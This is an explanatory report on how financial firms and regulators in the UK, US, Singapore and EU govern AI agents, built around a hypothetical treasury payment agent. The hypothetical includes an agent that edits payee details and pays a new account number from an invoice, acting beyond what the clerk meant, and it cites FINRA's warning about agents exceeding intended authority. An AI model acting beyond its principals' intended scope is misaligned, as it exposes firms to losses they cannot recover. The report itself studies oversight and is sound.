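# Governing AI agents in regulated finance: approvals, action limits and escalation to people

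## AI agents in finance and what they are allowed to do today

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software. Banks, brokers, insurers and payment firms use agents to write code, search records and answer customers, and a few use them, or plan to use them, to move money and place orders. Governing an agent mostly means deciding how much it may do without a person's approval. The firm's managers are still responsible for it under existing rules, a British regulator told Reuters in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025).

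How much to let an AI system do is a fairly new question in finance. Firms have used AI for decades, but mainly to predict. A model scores a card transaction for fraud or a borrower for the risk of default, and a person or a fixed program acts on the score. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, distinguishes older research on how well a model predicts or advises from research on agents, which is about how much a system should be allowed to do.

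People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". But Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market scan for the non-profit FinRegLab, found that some people also apply the word to advice chatbots that cannot act for the user. These chatbots raise questions about bad advice but not about approvals, because they take no actions that would need approving.

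An AI agent acts through tools, which are software functions it can call to do things such as read a balance or release a payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes tools as the agent's connection to outside resources. An action is one tool call with its particular inputs, such as using the payment tool to send £4,000 to a named supplier. The action space is everything the agent could bring about with its tools, singly or in sequence, and it is usually much larger than the list of tools suggests.

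### A treasury agent and one cycle of its work

A hypothetical mid-sized British manufacturer has about 400 suppliers and pays some of them in euros. Its finance team has a treasury agent that manages cash and payments with six tools.

| Tool | Example of an action | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read balances | Read the current account at 9 a.m. | There is nothing to undo |
| Prepare a payment | Draft £4,000 to a packaging supplier | Yes, until the payment's release |
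| Release a payment | Send the £4,000 now | No, unless the recipient or the banks help |
| Edit payee details | Change the supplier's account number | Yes, but not for payments already on their way |
| Buy foreign currency | Buy €50,000 | No; selling it back is a new trade at a new price |
| Send email | Tell the supplier that the money is coming | No; the company can only send a correction |

A clerk tells an AI agent in ordinary English to pay the attached invoices on time and never let the current account fall below £200,000. The agent's AI model plans to check the balance, add up the invoices, prepare the payments and release them. Its first tool call, to check the balance, is just a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the text, runs the function and returns the balance, £312,000.

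The invoices come to £140,000. The model now has the balance in its input, and paying them all would leave £172,000, so it changes the plan. It releases the £95,000 due this week and schedules the other £45,000 for Tuesday of next week, when a customer's money should have arrived. Each result goes back into the model's input and shapes the next call, until the model treats the goal as met. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, describes an agent's payment work as the same loop of proposing an action, executing the tool call and using the result in the next step. The company's money is unaffected until the surrounding software runs the call, so a firm can check an action just before then.

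Real systems already do parts of this job. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a digital bank's payment agent that extracts the amount and account details from a customer's request or a photograph of a bill, validates them, asks about anything unclear and executes the transfer. Judgement about cash is harder to test on live accounts, so *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025) tested it in simulation. One of ChatGPT's reasoning models managed liquidity during the day in a payment system between banks, under sudden shortages and competing priorities. With no special training, it kept precautionary reserves and ordered payments much as a prudent cash manager would, but it only made recommendations. Models have improved a lot since then.

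### Why a payment script is easier to govern

Companies automated payments long before AI agents existed. *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), a guide from Pay.UK, which runs Britain's instant payment system, defines a standing order as an instruction to pay a specified amount to a named beneficiary at regular intervals. A standing order can only repeat that one payment, so whoever approves it has seen everything it can do.

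A trading algorithm has more freedom to act. Quick and colleagues describe trading bots as programs that watch the market and trade independently in certain circumstances, within defined boundaries. Such a program can lose a lot of money in ways its programmers never foresaw, so it has its own controls. Still, someone who reads a conventional trading algorithm's code can list the kinds of action it can take: sending, changing and cancelling orders.

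Nobody can list the actions the treasury agent might take just by reading its goal. Suppose one of Monday's invoices shows a new account number for a supplier. The agent might email the supplier to ask, leave the invoice unpaid, pay the old account, or edit the payee details and pay the new one. No programmer specified these choices. Given the same invoices again, the agent might choose differently, because language models sample their output from a probability distribution. Quick and colleagues contrast this with older fraud and credit models, which return the same answer to the same inputs. They add that validating each component separately may not fully show how agents will interact and respond to outside events.

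With 400 payees on file and amounts to the penny up to £50,000, the release tool allows 400 × 5,000,000 different payments, or two billion. That is not very alarming, since every payment goes to a known supplier. But if the agent can also edit payee details, it can pay almost any account in the country in two steps, both of which a clerk performs in an ordinary week. If it also has email, it can send the company's bank balance to a stranger, a risk that someone who looked at the balance and email tools separately would not see.

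### What the company can undo, and for how long

Releasing a payment leaves the least time to cancel. Under regulation 83 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a payer in the UK cannot revoke a payment order once the payer's bank has received it, although a company of this size may have agreed other terms with its bank. If the order goes through a payment initiation service, a third party that instructs the bank on the customer's behalf, the payer loses the right to revoke it earlier, when they consent to the payment.

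A customer who makes an immediate payment online learns the outcome within 15 seconds, under the *Faster Payments System Principles*. The money usually arrives almost at once but occasionally takes up to two hours, according to Pay.UK's explainer *How Faster Payments work*, and nobody can cancel the payment after the bank has sent it. Banks hold back a small percentage of payments to check for fraud or money laundering, but a finance team cannot count on a particular payment being held.

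If the payer and bank have agreed a future date for a payment, the payer may revoke it until the end of the business day before. The finance team therefore has until the end of Monday to stop the £45,000 payment that the agent dated for Tuesday, and would have until the end of Friday to stop one dated for Monday. The bank holds forward-dated payments and standing orders until the day they are due, and some banks may accept cancellations after the legal deadline. A company can therefore give itself time to catch an agent's mistakes fairly easily, by having the agent date every payment at least one business day ahead. Urgent payments would then need another route, with its own rules.

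After the deadline the company can only ask for its money back. UK banks follow a common procedure for mistaken payments. Under the timetable in Nationwide's *I've paid the wrong account*, the building society contacts the recipient's bank within two working days, and that bank then has 18 working days to respond. People may therefore wait four weeks to learn whether they can reverse a mistake that an agent made in 15 seconds, and Nationwide does not guarantee that they will get the money back. *Credit Payment Recovery*, a guide from the UK bank Griffin, says the procedure covers errors of £25 or more from the last 36 months, on a best-endeavours basis. Payments through international providers can be even harder to recover. Currencycloud's *I've realized that the beneficiary details are wrong* offers a recall only for priority payments, allows one attempt per payment, and warns that success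 depends on the receiving bank and the beneficiary.

The other tools are less clear-cut than they look in the table. The finance team can quickly restore a supplier's old account number, but any payment the agent released in the meantime has already gone to the wrong account. A firm that checks only irreversible actions would not check the edit. It would check the payment, which by then matches the details on file. A firm does better to consider what each action makes possible next.

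### What firms allow now

The best figures on current practice come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, which the Bank published with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, on 26 October 2026. The two regulators gathered responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported these results:

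| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have agents deployed | 80% |
| Plan to introduce them within 12 months | 14% |
| Use agents for decision support | 80% |
| Have agents that execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have agents with conditional autonomy (a person must approve certain actions) | 22% |
| Have agents with broad autonomy (little human involvement in real time) | 2% |
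| Use or plan agents for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes | 9% at most |

The categories overlap, since a firm with a research assistant and a rule-bound reconciliation agent counts under both decision support and a level of autonomy. Decision support and the three levels of autonomy therefore add up to 150%, and subtracting one row from another doesn't give, for example, the share of firms whose agents only advise. The percentages also represent small numbers of firms, as 2% of 105 is two firms and 9% is about nine.

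The respondents are also not a representative sample. The regulators offer the results as evidence about the firms that took part. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, points out that the firms described themselves. The shares are percentages of firms, not of agents or actions, so a bank with a thousand agents counts as much as a broker with one.

The hardest figure to interpret is the 46% of firms that report agents acting within predefined rules, because Ruppert defines agents as working without them. Both can be true if the rules set limits and the agent chooses its own steps within them, which is roughly how a sensible firm would set up the treasury agent. Some of the 46% may equally be describing ordinary automation under a newer name. The published categories do not separate these two cases, which are very different for governance.

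Even with those caveats, the general picture is probably right. Firms deploy agents most widely for office productivity and coding. Deployment for automated customer communication is 16%, or 34% including planned deployments, well above that for any use that moves money. The large trading houses seem to restrict AI in a similar way. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This may change, since Ruppert lists trade execution among the six types of agent that American brokers are beginning to explore. The current limits fit fairly well with how easily mistakes can be reversed, since a person can usually discard a bad draft but cannot recover a bad payment, though the figures do not show that this is the firms' reason.

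The survey results are less reassuring about how well firms know their own systems. In the full survey, 94% of firms reported firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Only 24% claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. A firm in that position would struggle to describe what actions an agent it had bought could take, let alone limit them.

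A company that wants to give its treasury agent real authority must decide what a person approves, which could be every payment, a weekly batch or a standing grant of authority. It must also decide what to limit, which could be the amounts, the rate of payments, the payees or the systems the agent can reach. Finally, it must decide when the agent has to stop and escalate a decision to a person.

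## What financial regulators require

Financial regulators leave most decisions about approvals, action limits and escalation to firms. They hold a firm and its managers responsible for what an AI agent does, and several published advice about agents during 2026. They have said much less about which actions a person must approve, how much an agent may pay on its own, or when it must stop and ask a person.

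Almost everything that financial regulators have written specifically about AI agents is guidance. Guidance describes how a regulator interprets its rules or what it regards as good practice, and a firm may do things another way if it can defend the choice. Binding rules, which a regulator can penalise a firm for breaking, are mostly older and do not mention agents.

The manufacturer with the treasury agent is not a financial firm, so it does not need a regulator's permission to let software pay its bills. Financial rules affect it through its bank, and possibly through the company that supplies the agent. These rules would matter much more if the bank offered the agent to its customers.

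### The United Kingdom: managers answer for the agent

The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told MPs that it does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), a briefing by the law firm BCLP. The FCA instead relies on duties it already enforces, above all the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime.

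The Consumer Duty came into force in July 2023. Under the Duty, firms must prevent harm to customers that they could have foreseen, tell customers what they need to know, and help them work towards their financial goals (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). These requirements do not mention approvals, but a bank would struggle to defend letting an agent move customers' savings without approvals or limits, because it can easily foresee that the agent will sometimes send money to the wrong place. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms must establish how consumers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. For payments, the Duty protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so the manufacturer's bank would not owe it to the manufacturer.

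The senior managers regime makes named people responsible for parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act personally against the manager in charge of that area, provided it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Using AI does not reduce this responsibility, even where the firm has outsourced the system, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). In the Bank of England's survey, outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, DIGIT reports. A manager who let a supplier's agent release £50,000 payments without approval would have to explain why that was reasonable, and pointing to the supplier's assurances would probably be a weak defence.

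Firms also have a general duty to keep proper systems and controls. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, another law firm's guide, interprets this duty as calling for clear ownership of AI tools and "defined escalation routes" for risks. This is the closest the British rules come to requiring escalation, but it still falls well short, because an escalation route only establishes whom staff should call when they notice a problem. The firm has to work out for itself which payments an agent should stop at.

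The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page published on 24 November, applies these duties to agents. According to Albu, the regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. It expects a firm to show that it understands how much autonomy such a system has, what risks it creates and what controls those risks need, both in real time and in stress situations. Real-time control is a demanding standard for payments. A weekly review of an agent's payments would not meet it, because the bank could discover a bad payment days after the money has gone.

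Business Quarter reports that the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA has also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA evidently regards both individual approval and preset limits as legitimate, but a bank still has to decide which to use for a given payment, such as a £30 phone bill or a house deposit.

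Albu reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payment instructions from an AI agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The manufacturer's bank might therefore refuse the treasury agent's instructions, or accept them only under certain conditions.

The agent's supplier also has to check whether it needs authorisation itself. The FCA warned that a company does not escape this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, and payment services are among the activities that may need authorisation. Business Quarter notes that an application that only presented information can become regulated when it gains new functions. For example, a supplier that sells an agent for reading balances and drafting payments might become regulated when it adds a tool that releases those payments.

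The FCA had already published more general advice on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms, its talks with the industry and its AI testing programmes. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

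That advice suggests how guidance can come to work like a rule. Examples of good practice are not binding, but when something goes wrong, the FCA will ask whether a manager took reasonable steps, and a manager who ignored published examples of those steps will struggle to show that they did. Lawyers expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, has no AI rules either, though Addleshaw Goddard says the regulator's guidance on model risk has "enforcement bite".

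### The United States: an old duty to supervise

American brokers are similarly subject to a broad old rule and new advice. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, states that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, so a broker cannot excuse an agent's disastrous order by arguing that the rule was written for people. Rule 3110 covers only brokers, and American banks and insurers answer to other regulators.

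The same chapter lists risks particular to agents, two of which concern authority: an agent may act without a person's validation and approval, and it may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The words "actual or intended" cover two different failures. If the treasury agent sends payment to the new account number on Monday's invoice, it stays within its actual authority, because it has permission to edit payee details and release payments. But the clerk asked it to pay invoices on time and never meant it to decide where a supplier banks. Software can enforce permissions fairly easily, but enforcing what the clerk meant is much harder because the clerk never wrote it down.

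FINRA then says that firms "may wish to consider" where to put a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the agent's work. They may also wish to consider how to monitor which systems and data the agent accesses, track its actions and decisions, and restrict its behaviour. The answers may need to be specific to the type and scope of each agent. For generative AI in general, FINRA says firms may wish to consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias.

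FINRA's January 2026 note on agents, by Ruppert, repeats the list of risks and describes what brokers are trying. Its only comment on trade execution agents is that they operate "with varying levels of human oversight", and it sets no minimum level. Its disclaimer says the note creates no new requirements or new interpretations of old ones, and relieves nobody of existing duties.

The note gives a good reason why an old duty may be hard to apply to agents. Unlike employees, they lack tacit knowledge, and they may also lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. An experienced payments clerk knows that a supplier of twenty years rarely changes its bank details by unsigned email, and the clerk's supervisor relies on that knowledge without having written a procedure for it. A supervisor who replaces the clerk with an agent has to find such unwritten rules and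 turn them into limits or escalation conditions, and will probably discover some only after a loss.

### Singapore: approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps

Singapore has two relevant texts, and the one its financial regulator did not issue is more specific about agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028.

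MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, with clear accountability, and to set the firm's risk appetite, the amount of each kind of risk it is willing to take. Firms are also accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank can derive limits on agents' actions from its risk appetite. For example, if a board will accept a loss of at most £100,000 a day from agents' mistakes, staff can cap the amount agents may release each day without human review.

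MAS does not make that calculation. It tells institutions to assess how best to meet its expectations, given the nature and scale of their AI use. It intends to consult the industry in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful, so a bank that deploys a payment agent this winter will do so before any of this applies. The guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not in itself an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it judges how risky an institution is.

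The other text, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that covers digital industries. The framework is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, in finance or elsewhere. It recommends defining checkpoints in an agent's work that require a person's approval, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions", and limiting the tools and outside systems that an agent can reach.

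The framework distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide how to pursue its goal. The distinction is useful because a firm can change one without changing the other. The manufacturer could make the treasury agent safer by having a person approve changes to payee details, or by removing the editing tool and letting the clerk make those changes. Either way, the agent could still decide how to plan the week's payments. Removing the tool takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, and the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

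IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement, which fit the treasury agent roughly as follows.

| Level | When a person approves | What this could mean for the treasury agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | The clerk approves each step, even reading a balance |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment | The clerk approves each release and can take over at any time |
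| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a predefined amount | The clerk approves only releases above, say, £10,000 |
| Agent operates, human observes | None | The finance team audits the payments afterwards |

The framework's advice does not settle which level to use. An immediate payment is irreversible whether it is for £4 or £40,000, so a checkpoint at every irreversible action would put the agent at the second level. A checkpoint only at high-stakes actions would allow the third level and let small payments through without approval. Most firms will probably set a threshold by amount, because a person who must approve every small payment will soon stop reading them. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. Whatever the threshold, a firm should also treat changes to payee details as high-stakes,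 even though the clerk can undo them.

Unlike most of the other texts, the framework addresses whether approvals remain effective over time. It warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, and recommends regular audits of human oversight. The May 2026 version, which followed feedback from more than 60 companies, added monitoring of how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

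### The European Union: a power to override and to stop

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the one binding law here that deals expressly with human oversight of AI. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The high-risk systems it lists in finance are those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

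Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

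Article 14 mostly gives people powers to intervene. It does not require a person to approve each credit decision before it takes effect, and it does not list conditions for escalation. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it does require, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European legislators were therefore willing to specify who must approve a decision when a mistake seemed grave enough, but they did not do so for finance.

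The bigger gap is that the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out paying suppliers, moving a company's cash and trading shares. Article 14 would therefore not apply to a treasury agent in Frankfurt that released millions of euros a week. It might apply if the company also used the agent to decide which self-employed customers could pay later, since that involves judging the creditworthiness of individuals. The list is based on harm to people's safety and fundamental rights, and a wrong payment between two companies is a different sort of harm.

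The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states then both backed a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

### What the texts leave for firms to fill in

| Text | Status | Whom it covers | From when | On approval, limits and escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
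| UK Consumer Duty | Binding | Firms serving retail customers | July 2023 | Avoid foreseeable harm; no specific controls |
| UK senior managers regime | Binding | Senior managers at banks, insurers and most other regulated firms | In force | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches |
| FCA page on agents and good-practice examples | Guidance on existing duties | Regulated firms; the page also covers technology providers and social media platforms | October and November 2026 | Understand the agent's autonomy; control risks in real time |
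| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding | US brokers that are FINRA members | In force | Keep a reasonably designed supervisory system |
| FINRA's 2026 report and January note | Guidance | The same brokers | Current | Consider where to place human oversight and how to restrict actions |
| MAS Guidelines | Guidance that supervisors take into account | All financial institutions in Singapore | October 2027 and October 2028 | Board oversight and risk appetite; consultation on agents in 2027 |
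| IMDA framework | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation deploying agents | May 2026 | Approval at high-stakes or irreversible actions; limits on tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding | High-risk systems, including credit scoring of individuals | December 2027 after the delay | Ability to override, reverse and stop |

These texts set few numerical limits for payments. FINRA's two documents and Article 14 contain no amount above which a person must approve a financial transaction. IMDA mentions a "predefined amount" in an example but leaves the organisation to choose it. MAS lets each institution decide how to meet its expectations, and the FCA leaves the customer or the firm to choose the preset limits. The texts also leave transaction rates open. An agent could send a thousand payments in a minute, which was never a concern with clerks. For US brokers, the only standard Rule 3110 provides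 for this is that supervision be "reasonably designed".

Escalation gets the least attention in these texts. Most of them cover where people should be involved in the process, but a firm also needs to know what should make an agent stop, such as an unfamiliar payee, a conflict between two documents or a balance that doesn't match. IMDA comes closest to specifying this, with approval at "critical steps or failures", but a firm has to turn that phrase into conditions that software can test.

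### Principles or prescription

The usual defence of this vagueness is that agents change too fast for detailed rules. A firm can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon. A list of permitted actions would not cover that tool, but a duty to avoid foreseeable harm would apply immediately. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* likewise supports technology-neutral regulation over new regimes for AI. Tan also reports "strong support" among respondents to MAS's consultation for a principles-based approach in proportion to risk, though many of them were presumably institutions that would have to obey anything stricter.

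Fixed thresholds become outdated, as the British limit on contactless card payments shows. Shoppers have to enter a PIN above this limit, which makes it a threshold for human approval. It began at £10 in 2007 and reached £100 in 2021 after several increases, and the FCA later decided to let firms set their own limits. A legal threshold for agents would probably need revising more often, since agents improve every few months. It would also suit some firms badly from the start, because a £10,000 mistake is minor for a large bank but could stop a small builder from paying wages.

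The case against broad principles is that firms cannot tell when they have done enough. Latham & Watkins reports in LawFuel that firms welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI rules, but found it hard to apply the existing framework to new and untested situations. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of 2026. The FCA received 67 responses when it consulted on a scheme for testing AI with firms. According to Freshfields, respondents hoped the scheme would narrow the gap between principles and practice and reduce the uncertainty that often stalls AI projects. The government's plan also identifies practical application as part of the remaining problem.

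The principle of human oversight is less clear than it sounds. Covington's *UK Financial Services Regulators Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026) records participants' doubts about how a "human-in-the-loop" can be meaningful as AI systems take on more decisions. A bank could put a person in the loop by having one employee approve 3,000 payments a day, or by having a specialist examine the ten most unusual ones. The second arrangement would almost certainly catch more errors, but a regulator that asks only whether a person is in the loop would treat the two alike.

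Uncertainty also affects firms unequally. A cautious bank may bar agents from handling money because it can't tell what the regulator would accept. The survey finding that at most 9% of firms use or plan to use agents for trades, payments or customer outcomes is consistent with this, though firms may have other reasons. A bolder bank may decide that minimal controls are reasonable and learn from an investigation that they were not. Under broad principles, the standard may become clear only through an enforcement case, after the firm's customers have already lost money.

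The MPs wanted practical guidance, and the FCA has started to supply it. Almost nobody in this debate is asking for payment thresholds in law. The disagreement is over how specific the guidance should become and whether existing duties will still fit when agents do more. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, called the British framework a "credible foundation" but said mismatches could emerge as AI grows more autonomous. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime to stay as they are, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

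A sensible middle course is for regulators to require each firm to set its own numerical limits. The American market access rule already does this by making brokers block orders above credit or capital thresholds that the brokers set in advance. A similar rule for agents would require each firm to write down what its agent may do alone, the amount above which a person must approve, and what makes the agent stop, with reasons for each. Supervisors could then check whether the agent kept to its limits and compare limits across banks. A firm could still set a limit too high to have any effect, but it would have to do so in writing, under a senior manager's name.

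A firm that wrote down a figure would also have to say what it applies to. Suppose the manufacturer requires approval for any payment above £10,000. If this week's £95,000 is made up of twenty invoices of £4,750 each, the treasury agent can release all of it without approval.

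## What a person approves: an action, a batch or a mandate

A clerk who approves a week's twenty payments of £4,750 separately can easily miss that they total £95,000. Approving them as one batch would show the clerk the total, but the clerk would probably check each account number less closely. Approval granularity, the size of what a person approves at once, therefore affects which mistakes that person can see as well as how long the work takes.

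### Five sizes of approval

| What the person approves | What they see | What can change before the money moves | What tends to slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One payment, with its payee and amount | The account number, if the approval covers only a name | Duplicates, split payments, excessive totals |
| A plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The steps, as results come in | Wrong inputs, such as a misread amount |
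| A batch | A list of payments and its total | Single lines, unless software locks the list | One bad line among many |
| A class of actions, under a mandate | A purpose and a set of limits | Almost everything, including prices and the agent's own model | Any mistake within the limits |
| Nothing beforehand, but a sample afterwards | Some completed payments | Nothing, because the money has gone | Rare errors, and losses the firm cannot recover |

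A person who approves each action separately can miss problems that show up only across several actions. If a supplier sends the same £4,000 invoice twice, a clerk may approve both payments hours apart because each looks correct on its own. Payment details can also change after approval. If the clerk approves a payment to "the packaging supplier" and the agent edits that supplier's account number before the money is sent, the payment goes to an account the clerk never saw. An approval should therefore cover the exact account number and amount, and lapse if either changes.

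An agent may have good reason to depart from an approved plan. If the clerk had approved a plan to pay all £140,000 of the first week's invoices, the agent's decision to hold back £45,000 to keep the balance above £200,000 would have been sensible but unapproved. A company can allow for this by letting the agent delay or drop payments in an approved plan, but never add payments or increase them. IMDA also suggests letting people edit a complex plan before the agent starts, since a yes-or-no choice makes little use of what the reviewer knows.

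A mandate is a standing grant of authority that states a purpose, permitted actions, limits and an expiry date. A person approves it once, and the agent may then act hundreds of times. Small approvals can turn into mandates by accident. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. If the agent later proposes a similar but riskier command, the software can require fresh approval. In finance, a "don't ask again" box next to a £4,000 supplier payment would turn approval of that payment into a mandate with no limit and no end date.

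Reviewing a sample afterwards works best where the firm can undo mistakes. Dayos, a business software company in the same set of case studies, lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. Engineers approve harder fixes in advance, and the agent does not touch security changes. Dayos can review the requests the agent resolves alone after the fact because those actions are all reversible, unlike a released payment.

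### Scales of autonomy

Published scales of agent autonomy measure something slightly different, which is how large a part a person plays in the agent's work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

1. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
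3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but has no other control.

IMDA's four levels of human involvement draw on this scale. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A company can make a very capable agent request approval before every payment, or let a simple one run unattended. It can also upgrade an agent's model without giving the agent more freedom.

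Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. It adopts the five user roles to sort agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The same label can mean different things on different scales, so a bank policy that allowed "consultant-level" agents would be ambiguous. On a scale of agents' roles, a "consultant" is an AI system that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the person and the agent leads.

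These scales also don't record how much each approval covers. An approver at the fourth level might approve one payment or a batch of 2,000. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can unlock a risky result with one simple approval, the fourth level is about as risky as the fifth. A firm that reports only its agents' level therefore omits much of what a regulator would want to know.

### What it costs to approve 2,000 payments

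The manufacturer makes perhaps 30 payments a day, and a clerk who spent two minutes on each could check them all in an hour. Suppose its parent group then has the same agent handle payments for all its subsidiaries, 2,000 a day. Checking every one would take about 67 hours, a day's work for nine people. Checking only the largest 3%, or 60 payments, would take two hours.

The second scheme, which almost any finance director would choose, leaves 1,940 payments a day unreviewed. Suppose the largest 60 payments are all above £10,000 and total £2.4 million, while the rest average £600 and total about £1.2 million. The reviewer then sees two-thirds of the money but 3% of the payments. A fraudulent invoice for £9,000 would never reach the reviewer, and neither would the agent's own small mistakes, which can add up. If the agent overpaid every small invoice by 5%, the group would lose about £58,000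 a day, more than the average large payment.

The group can't identify the largest 3% of payments until the day's list is complete, so it must either hold every payment until then or use a fixed amount as the threshold. A fixed amount is simpler, but suppliers and fraudsters can learn it.

Two more hours a day would let the reviewer check a random 60 of the other 1,940. This helps a lot with some errors and hardly at all with others, even if the reviewer recognises every wrong payment in the sample:

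| Wrong payments among the 1,940 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 19 (about 1%) | About 45% |
| 97 (5%) | About 95% |

An error that affects 1% of payments every day has about a 95% chance of appearing in the samples within five working days, but a single diverted payment will probably never appear. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding faults in the agent than individual frauds. If it can, the group should sample payments before releasing them, because the work is the same and it could hold the rest of the day's payments if it found a problem.

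### Longer tasks make step-by-step approval costlier

A payment run consists of many short actions that are mostly independent of each other. Agents can increasingly do long jobs in which each step depends on the last, such as finding out why a year of supplier accounts does not match the bank statements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so it measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a run of 2,000 payments would likewise be a short task done 2,000 times.

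In March 2025, AI models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

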